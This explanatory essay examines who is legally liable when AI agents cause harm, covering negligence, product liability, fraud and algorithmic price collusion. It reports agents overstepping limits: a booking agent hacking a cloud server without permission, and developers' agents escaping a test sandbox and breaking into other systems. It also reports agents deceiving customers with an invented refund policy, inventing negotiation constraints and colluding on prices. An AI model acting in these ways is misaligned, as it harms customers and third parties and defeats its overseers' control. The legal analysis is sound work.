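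A developer is much less likely to be liable when a person misuses its system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains this with the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some buyers may stab people, but it is not generally liable, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer would be liable for misuse only if the system was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

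If a retailer orders its agent to reject valid claims, it is like the criminal with the knife, and the developer would have a good defence. In the invented case, the retailer asked for profit, which is a normal business goal and hardly counts as misuse. Nobody ordered the agent to reject valid claims; it chose that method itself. If a court treated that choice as breaking the chain of causation, there might be nobody to sue, since an agent is not a person.

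The taskforce also distinguished between products made for one job and products made for many. Tom Whittaker, who advised on the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence, but in most circumstances the developer of a general-purpose model is not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. An agent builder that sells a refund agent has made a narrowly targeted application. The model's developer would claim that its model is general-purpose, because refunds are one of thousands of things it can do. That argument would be weaker for customer service than for an obscure use, because businesses commonly use AI for customer service.

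Liability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes what happened. In negligence, a company generally must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not how it came about. The IMDA group gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company using it may not have foreseen the theft, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people money.

The UK taskforce's exception refers to kinds of acts, which could be narrower than types of harm. Any maker of a customer-service agent should foresee that it may tell customers something false, but fewer would have foreseen, before 2026, that it might invent a policy to protect quarterly profit. A developer will therefore prefer the more specific description of what the agent did, while a customer will prefer the more general one.

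The taskforce concluded that if the harm was unforeseeable and no strict liability applies, the risk "lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. The Law Gazette reports that lawyers raised such "liability gaps" during the consultation, including harm that occurs even though deploying the AI was reasonable. The taskforce deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be.

### Do published tests make misconduct foreseeable?

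Some members of the IMDA group suggested that everyone who makes or uses an agent has accepted the risk, because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably. Taken literally, this would make every harm foreseeable. But the group recognised that a claimant would still struggle unless she could name a defined type of harm.

Published tests can help an injured customer show that a developer knew about a risk. The withheld refunds, lies to suppliers and cartels that Andon Labs reported in 2026 are warnings about specific kinds of misconduct. A developer would struggle to claim that it didn't know about tests on its own model, particularly if it advertised the model's profits from those tests.

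The value of these tests as evidence would still depend on when they were run and which model they tested. A court judges care by what a company should have known at the time, so a test from September is weak evidence against a company that sold an agent the previous January and never updated it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers cannot use this defence for long, because it learns of the results and can change the model or stop supplying it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every refund in the simulator, while GPT-5.5 paid them all, so the Claude result would be weak evidence against the maker of GPT-5.5.

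The developer's best reply is probably that a simulated vending machine, with an instruction to do whatever it takes, is very different from a retailer's refund desk. That might persuade a court that the developer had no reason to expect 20,000 refusals. It is less likely to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen any refusals. An agent builder could also easily have repeated the test with real returns policies.

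A maker's published tests can be evidence both for and against it. A warning that an agent sometimes refuses valid claims proves that the maker foresaw the problem. It is also evidence of care, because the retailer can then add safeguards or choose another agent. A general warning that agents can act unexpectedly is much less useful because it does not identify a specific problem to guard against.

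### Alice's agent and the midnight booking

The IMDA group tested these rules on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for it. She keeps her card details in a document hosted by Z, a cloud company, and tells the agent to ask permission before doing anything high-impact. One night she asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. Z loses money, and the agent accidentally makes other people's files public. Some of those people become victims of identity theft.

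In its reasoning trace, the agent recognised that this was the kind of action it should ask about. It went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. In a similar case in Australia, Axios reports, a man's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class and bumped someone else out.

| Party | What care might have required | Difficulty in blaming it |
|---|---|---|
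| Developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing remaining faults | It has no direct relationship with Z |
| Maker of the browser tool | Blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Testing the agent, offering approval steps and disclosing risks | It may have done all of this |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first, and monitoring it | She told it to ask, and watching it constantly would be a heavy burden |
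| Z | Standard security | It had standard security |

Under a negligence regime, Z and the people whose files leaked might have to bear their own losses. Everyone they could sue may have taken reasonable care, and a court might also find the harm too remote, because hacking a cloud company is such an extreme escalation from booking a class.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. The law could make a defined group, such as the developer, Company Y and the deployer, liable together and let victims claim from any of them. Or it could name one company to pay first and recover the others' shares later. If Z lost $100,000, Y might pay the whole sum and then get $40,000 back from the developer, depending on how much each had controlled. Z would not have to wait for the technical arguments over those shares, which could take years. The group was divided on whether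 strict liability suits agents. It discussed a compromise that would limit claims to victims one or two steps away from the agent.

The refund case differs from Alice's because the retailer still has the customers' money. If the makers paid 40% of the $760,000, the retailer would keep $304,000 that it was never entitled to. The retailer should therefore repay all of it, whatever the makers did wrong. The companies can sensibly divide only the additional costs, such as tracing 19,000 customers and paying lawyers.

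### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union already has strict liability for defective products and is about to extend it. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It resolves a long-running dispute by counting software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. AI developers and agent builders count as manufacturers, including retailers that build agents for their own use.

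The directive is generous to victims in several respects. If a defective model is a component of a defective agent, an injured person can claim all of her loss from either company. No contract can limit what they owe her. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. Published tests would therefore weaken this defence as well.

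None of this helps a customer whose refund never arrived. The directive compensates only these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

It also states that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Lost money counts only when it results from one of the listed kinds of damage, as when an injured person cannot work. A customer who was overcharged or who believed a made-up returns policy therefore gets nothing under it.

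The directive would not help anyone in the Singapore hypothetical either. Z is a company, and only human beings can claim. The other victims suffered a data leak and financial loss, and the directive excludes both.

The position would change if the agent's lie led to an injury. Suppose it told the customer that the crack in her kettle was normal product variation, and the kettle then scalded her. The directive covers burns, but she would still have to show that the agent was defective, and its makers might reply that the directive does not treat information as a product.

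The directive does not affect other claims, so the customer keeps her contract claim against the retailer, and national law may give her further claims. French law generally lets victims recover pure economic loss from someone whose fault caused it, while Germany's main negligence rule does not. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, the proposal covered damage from an AI system's output or from its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

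Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably does not cover software unless it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing how the product liability rules apply to AI and other software.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US hiring case offers another way to hold a maker liable. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

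US discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act for them. Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent, while Workday described itself as a neutral supplier of software. In July 2024 the court let Mobley's claim go ahead. The law firm Akin Gump explains that the employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

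Treating the company that supplies the software as the legal agent avoids the difficulty of applying agency law to software, because a company can be a legal agent. This argument would fit an agent builder that runs a retailer's refund desk as a service and decides which claims to pay. It fits less well for a developer that only supplies a model for others to build on.

A cheated customer could not copy Mobley's claim, because it rests on the wording of discrimination law. She would need a consumer law that also covers those who act on a business's behalf. Mobley also needs to prove only that the software put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage, not that Workday meant to discriminate.

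Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reported at the start of July that Judge Rita Lin had largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have the claims dismissed. The court has approved notices to other applicants, potentially millions of people, and ordered Workday to hand over its list of customers, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. The same law firm expects Workday and the employers to dispute who pays. In late August, CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reported a further ruling on what evidence the two sides must exchange. These rulings allow the claims to continue, but do not establish that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

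### Contracts that leave the retailer to pay

The contract between the companies usually decides which of them bears a loss. If the invented retailer had accepted the "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright quotes, the provider would cite it if the retailer repaid its customers and then asked the provider to share the cost.

Other common terms have a similar effect. One limits what a supplier can owe to the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the retailer pays $5,000 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $60,000, however much the false policy cost. Another, called an indemnity, makes one company cover claims against the other. If a shopper won a case against the developer, for example, the retailer might have to reimburse the developer.

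A retailer can sometimes challenge these terms. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to disregard a clause that unreasonably excludes liability for negligence, even between businesses. A small shop that clicked "accept" on standard terms has a better chance than a chain whose lawyers negotiated their contract.

These terms do not bind the retailer's customers, and the retailer cannot change that by copying them into its own terms of sale, at least for faulty goods in the UK. If a customer sued the developer in negligence, the developer might argue that its disclaimer shows it never took on a duty to people outside the contract. That argument could influence a court in a close case, but the disclaimer would carry less weight than a term the customer had accepted.

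Alice's position is different because she uses her own agent and accepted Company Y's terms. The IMDA group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving people like her with all the risk. It thought developers should describe an agent's limits in language ordinary users understand, and should not overstate its reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

### When developers' own agents break in

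In the summer of 2026, model developers' own agents harmed other companies, with no retailer or agent builder involved. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

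A developer that runs its own agent is also the deployer, so it cannot blame someone else for deploying the agent carelessly. It is less clear whether the developer violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, if its agent hacks a system without any person telling it to.

On 1 October, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

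Under the "reason to know" standard, a developer would risk liability by ignoring a published test showing that its agent can hack. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that cheats 19,000 customers out of their refunds without breaking into a computer.

Other proposals in Congress are broader. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems. It would also let a deployer ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). For a refund agent, that could put liability on the wrong party, since the deployer has the money. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.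 Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate shopping agents that work for consumers, but would not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

The Hawley-Murphy bill had not passed by 9 November and will lapse when the current session of Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump, who could veto it, has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

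## Can a company commit fraud if only its agent knew?

A company probably cannot commit fraud under current English or US law if only its AI agent knew. Fraud needs a person who knew a statement was false, or at least did not care whether it was true, and an AI agent is not a person. The invented retailer still owes its customers their refunds and has probably broken consumer law. If a clerk had written the same 20,000 refusals, knowing the policy did not exist, the retailer could also face claims and charges for fraud. Because the agent wrote them, the retailer probably faces neither until somebody on its staff finds out.

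### What fraud adds to an ordinary claim

English lawyers call the civil version of fraud deceit. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a person commits deceit by making a false statement they do not believe, intending others to believe it, and being believed. Carelessness is not enough. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, although it still needed official consent. An investor sued for deceit and lost because the directors had honestly believed what they said.

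A crime requires both conduct and a state of mind (mens rea). Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud if she dishonestly makes a statement that she knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intends to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. US prosecutors must prove intent to defraud in wire fraud cases.

A customer who only wants her $40 does not need to prove any of this. Fraud matters more when her other claims fail. Deceit covers purely financial loss even when the defendant owed her no duty of care, so she might be able to use it against an agent builder that knew its product lied to people. It also covers a customer who gives up a valid claim because of a lie. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) explains that misrepresentation in contract law requires a false statement that led someone to enter a contract. It therefore does not cover these customers, who had already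 bought their kettles.

Fraud law can also help retailers. CMS's *LLM let you down* points out that a contract cannot exclude liability for fraud. If a supplier lied about how its agent treats customers, the retailer could therefore recover more than a year's fees in damages, even if the contract set that limit. The retailer would need to show that someone at the supplier knew the sales claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, and CMS expects knowledge to be extremely difficult to prove.

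### Nobody at the retailer lied

The refund agent's reasoning trace might contain a statement that no such policy exists, much as Claude Fable 5's trace included a statement that price-fixing is illegal. An employee's email saying the same thing would give prosecutors most of their case, but the agent's trace does not show that any person knew, and nobody at the retailer did.

English courts have refused to find deceit by combining one honest person's false statement with another's knowledge of the truth. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent praised a bungalow to its buyers without knowing that it had serious structural problems. The owner knew about the problems but not what the estate agent was saying. The buyers lost their claim for deceit because neither man had been dishonest. The result would have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the estate agent ignorant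 so that the agent would mislead buyers in good faith. A manager who gives an AI agent a vague goal in the hope that it will lie for her is like that dishonest owner. A manager who never thought about whether it would lie is closer to the real owner, Mr Strain, and may have a better defence than his, since she did not know the truth that the AI agent concealed.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a similar view in July 2026. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce thought a chatbot's false statement could lead to a claim for deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about whether it was true, and intended someone to believe it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English case decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. That should be a smaller obstacle for the retailer's customers than proving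 the state of mind deceit requires, because the Taskforce accepted that a business may be liable when it presents a chatbot as speaking for it.

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, addresses the same difficulty. In its example, as described by PPC Land, a company uses an autonomous system to write to investors. If no human checks the individual statements, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone had the knowledge or intent the offence requires.

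### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it the state of mind of someone who works for it, and in the US that can be almost any employee. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates its staff had paid to sugar shippers. A company can now be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if managers had forbidden it. For example, a retailer could be guilty of fraud if a refund clerk made up a policy to please her boss.

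Some US courts also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not reported it. The court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. A court could do the same with what the retailer's finance department and its call centre each knew about the refusals. But courts have generally refused to find an intent to defraud by combining what different employees knew.

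English criminal law traditionally attributed fault to a company only when someone much more senior was at fault. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had charged a customer full price for washing powder that a poster advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager had failed to check the stock. Tesco escaped conviction because the House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not the company's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule for fraud and other economic crimes, so a company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within her authority.

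An AI agent fits neither country's rule. US courts attribute to a company the intent of the people who act for it, and current US agency law treats software as an instrument of its user. In England, an agent that ran a retailer's whole returns operation might do a senior manager's work, but the 2023 Act defines a senior manager as an individual, meaning a human being.

### What the programmer knew

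*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a cryptocurrency case in the Singapore Court of Appeal, was about mistake in contract, not fraud, but it shows whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal, and at what time. Maxime Boonen, a director of the trading company B2C2, had written its software to offer one ether, a cryptocurrency, for ten bitcoin whenever it found too few other offers to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's exchange removed most of those offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin from two other customers' accounts for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

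Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 had knowingly profited from a mistake. The majority held that nobody at B2C2 could have known about the mistake when the programs made the trades, so the court had to consider what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. It included the later period because someone who discovers a problem and leaves the program running to exploit it should not escape responsibility. The majority did not require Boonen to have foreseen the exact mistake, writing that "Programmers are not expected to be prophets." But he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2, not to exploit anyone, so the trades stood.

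The rule about later knowledge would help the retailer's customers. If the manager read the complaints in April and left the agent running until June, a court following *Quoine* could consider what she knew from April onwards. Fraud would be harder to prove for the months before April. Boonen's program did only what he had written, so each price could be traced to a choice he made, but the false policy can't be traced to a choice by the retailer's manager or the model's engineers.

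Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have let a court set the trades aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. Any honest clerk who compared the agent's refusals with the rulebook would have seen that they were wrong. Mance's test is a fair way to decide who keeps the money, and a court can apply it without working out what a programmer was thinking. But it is a poor way to decide who committed fraud, because it would hold a real manager responsible for what a hypothetical person would have noticed.

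### Proposals to replace or reconstruct intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, instead of looking for a state of mind in software. They would also require the people and companies behind the program to take reasonable care. They argue that rules about intent mainly protect human freedom, which software doesn't have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man who had sent threatening messages understood that they might frighten someone, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. They also think nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

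Ayres and Balkin's argument is convincing for the agent but not for its manager, who can go to prison. If reasonable care replaced knowledge in the law of fraud, a manager who forgot to test the agent would be guilty of the same crime as one who wrote the lie. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not to fraud. They compare a language model that falsely accuses someone of crimes to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. The equivalent for falsely refused refunds would be a negligence claim, which customers can already try to bring. Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules for a human who writes a prompt to get a defamatory answer, and a manager who words a goal to get false refusals deserves the same treatment.

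*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) keeps the requirement of human fault and treats the agent's behaviour as evidence of it. Under this proposal, courts would use how the agent pursued its goal as a substitute for evidence of intent, and what it predicted as a substitute for evidence of foresight. The agent's safeguards would help show whether the people behind it took enough care. A diagram of who and what influenced whom would then help divide the fault among the developer, the deployer and others.

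Suppose the retailer's records show that the agent refused mostly small claims, after predicting that few of those customers would complain, and that nobody had installed a check on the policies it cited. The missing check is good evidence of carelessness. The pattern of refusals is weaker evidence of intent, because an honest manager and a dishonest one could give the agent the same goal and get the same pattern. To decide whether the manager was honest, a court would need evidence of what the manager knew about agents like this one, such as test results, complaints or an earlier incident.

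A third proposal comes from Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that intent in law has never been a simple report of what is in someone's head, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies. In civil cases, they would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the business behind the agent. As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, explain, the decision would depend on five factors, which are not yet an established legal test:

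| Factor | At the invented retailer |
|---|---|
| Gap between instructions and conduct | Wide: managers asked for profit, and the agent made up a policy |
| Persistence towards a goal | Strong: 20,000 refusals in a quarter |
| Encouraging people to rely on it | Strong: it tells customers about the retailer's own policy |
| Opacity | Mixed: staff can read the refusals but may not be able to explain them |
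| Setting | Consumers, but small sums and no special danger |

On these factors, a civil court might well treat the refusals as intentional. The retailer would already be vicariously liable if an employee had defrauded the customers, however carefully it had supervised her. It could object to being liable for fraud however careful it was with the software, but it is hard to see why replacing the employee with software should improve its position.

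Gervais and Nay do not extend the proposal to crime. They think punishment makes sense only for those who can deserve blame, which excludes AI systems, so they would look for a guilty mind among the people who deployed the system.

### Recklessness and deliberate ignorance

Many US criminal codes define recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that the growing evidence about agents makes it harder for managers to say they were unaware of the risk. In their own experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, one told to keep costs down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents made up budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. The experiment is limited evidence about refunds, since human negotiators also bluff about their budgets. Gervais and Nay also used an AI coding tool to design and run the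 experiment and make a first evaluation of the results. Andon Labs' tests, in which agents withheld refunds, are closer to the retailer's case.

Knowing that agents sometimes say false things cannot be enough for fraud, or almost every business with a chatbot would be guilty. Under the Fraud Act, someone who knows that a statement "might be" false has the required knowledge, but she must also be dishonest and intend to gain by the statement. English courts judge dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, applied to what the defendant actually knew or believed. A manager who knows that her agent makes occasional errors, and pays people back when it does, is not dishonest by that standard. But a manager is probably dishonest if she notices that the errors nearly always save the company money and decides not to fix them for that reason.

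Some managers may arrange not to find out what their agent is doing. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believed a fact was highly likely to be true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

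Gervais and Nay suggest that failing to stress-test an agent in a high-risk setting could support an inference that the deployer was aware of the danger. That seems too favourable to prosecutors under *Global-Tech*, because a manager who never thinks of testing has not taken a deliberate step to avoid learning of the danger. The case against her would be much stronger if the call centre had told her about a policy nobody recognised and she had responded by cancelling the weekly review of refusals.

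### Failing to prevent fraud

In the UK, a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud even if its senior managers didn't know about the fraud. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and applies when an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its customers. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. If it is convicted, a court can impose an unlimited fine. According to Proskauer, an organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The invented retailer, with sales of $200 million, would meet the turnover threshold and very likely one of the others.

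WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) warns that a company's use of AI might expose it to the offence of failure to prevent fraud. Whether an AI agent can trigger the offence depends on whether it counts as an associated person. The government's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), mentions employees, agents and subsidiaries, and JD Supra adds anyone else who "performs services for or on behalf of the organisation".

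An AI refund agent is very unlikely to count as an associated person, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. It performs a service for the retailer, but the wording covers only a "person", which in English statutes normally means a human being, a company or another body of people. Software is none of these. Even if a court read "person" to include software, it would also have to find that the agent had committed a fraud, with the dishonesty and knowledge that fraud requires.

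The offence can still apply if a human finds out. Suppose the supervisor discovers that the policy is false but leaves the agent running because the savings make her department look good. English criminal law has long held that someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper, such as a young child, is the one who committed it. Prosecutors could argue that the supervisor used the agent in the same way. The retailer would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures, even though she is too junior to count as a senior manager.

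The company that built the agent could also be an associated person, because it may provide services to the retailer. If its staff knew that the agent invented policies and supplied it anyway to raise the retailer's profits, they might have committed fraud for the retailer's benefit. According to Mondaq, the offence does not apply if the associated person did not intend to benefit the organisation or its customers.

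The table shows how much depends on who knew. It assumes that anyone who found out acted dishonestly and for the retailer's benefit.

| Who knew the policy was false | Fraud by the company, US | Fraud by the company, England | Failure to prevent fraud, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Two departments with half the facts each | Unlikely | No | Very unlikely |
| A supervisor who left the agent running | Probably | No | Probably, unless the retailer had reasonable procedures |
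| A senior manager who left it running | Probably | Probably | Probably, unless the retailer had reasonable procedures |

### Can a company be guilty when no human is?

Parliament could close the gap in the top row by making a company guilty whenever its AI agent does something that would be fraud if an employee did it. Critics can cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them, believing that the air force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because a thief must intend to steal. If a company can be convicted of fraud when nobody in it meant to deceive anyone, the public can no longer infer from a fraud conviction that somebody was dishonest. Gervais and Nay also worry that stretching mens rea too far would damage the credibility of criminal law.

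The objection has some historical support. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom courts could question, prosecute and have replaced. She is arguing against making AI a legal person, but her point also applies here. When a court convicts a company of fraud, it has normally found a human whose dishonesty it can attribute to the company.

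One reply draws on Christian List's view that a company can bear responsibility in its own right. This is a good argument for punishing the retailer, but its wrong was failing to check on its agent, and the offence should be labelled as that rather than as fraud. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could make it a crime to create an unjustifiable risk by deploying an agent without adequate control, much as reckless endangerment is already a crime even when nobody gets hurt. They would reserve such offences for high-risk settings, and a case about $40 refunds might not qualify.

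English consumer law also contains criminal offences that need no proof of intent. Tesco faced a charge for one of these offences over the washing powder, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains modern versions. A business can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions, but the invented retailer would struggle to show this. It could therefore have committed a crime, though not fraud, even if nobody there knew about the false policy.

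## Who is liable when pricing agents raise prices?

Businesses are liable if they agree with their rivals to keep prices high, even if software carries out the agreement. If each business's agent learns by itself to keep prices high, usually nobody is liable, although customers may pay just as much. A customer can rely on her contract to claim a refund for a cracked kettle, but if she simply paid too much, she usually has to rely on competition law because she accepted the price.

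### How a program learns not to cut its price

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $30. While both charge $40, each sells ten a day and makes $100. If one shop cuts its price to $38, it sells 16 and makes $128. If the other matches the cut the next day, each sells ten at $38 and makes $80. The first shop gains $28 for one day, then loses $20 a day for as long as the lower prices last. A shop that expects its rival to match quickly has good reason not to cut its price.

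*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in a simulated market that two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. The programs used Q-learning, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both firms charged last time. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates the estimate afterwards. If a random price cut leads the other program to cut its price too, the estimate for cutting falls.

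The programs consistently learned to charge more than firms would under competition. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

### A measure of collusion

Researchers often measure collusion by comparing the firms' profit with two benchmarks:

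(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm sets the best price for itself, given what the others charge. The monopoly profit is what it would earn if a single owner set all the prices. If these are $100 and $160 and the firm earns $142, it has captured $42 of the $60 in extra profit that a monopoly would bring, so its score is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.7.

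The score can mislead because it depends on profit, not on what customers pay. If agents charge more than a monopolist would, they lose so many sales that their score falls, even though their customers are worse off than under a monopoly.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, so some economists doubted that businesses would use them this way. Language models don't have this drawback. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. They soon charged more than the competitive price. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

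Small changes to the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another pointed out that a lower price usually means more units sold. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, those agents set substantially higher prices. A manager could therefore raise prices by changing a few harmless-looking words.

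Telling an agent not to collude is an obvious precaution, but it may not work. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) reports that collusion persisted when a small DeepSeek model was given this instruction. In the study's market, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.93.

| Model and instruction | Average price | Collusion score |
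|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 |

The DeepSeek agents' score fell, but customers paid more. The margin of error around 0.19 includes zero, so this looks more like bad pricing than successful collusion. Even so, the result shows that a business can't rely on the instruction without checking what its agent charges. It is not evidence that AI agents in general collude against instructions, because GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction and charged the competitive price.

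### How robust are the high prices?

Most of these experiments pair two identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested less uniform markets, mostly with a larger DeepSeek model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One told to maximise long-run profit, one only immediate profit | 10% |
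| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three agents told to maximise long-run profit | 36% |
| Four such agents | 11% |
| Five such agents | 3% |

An agent that cannot see its rival's prices cannot punish the rival for cutting them, which helps explain the 7%. With five sellers, the agents never settled into lasting collusion. Telling two GPT-5-mini agents not to collude also lowered their prices, from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it.

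The business that deploys a pricing agent chooses what information it sees and how often it revises its pricing. These choices can affect prices even when the products are identical, although most simpler pricing programs end up competing in such markets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices.

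Agents can charge high prices without punishing each other's price cuts. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Of nine language models with no special training in pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Others charged high prices because they followed crude rules or were confused by the currency. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

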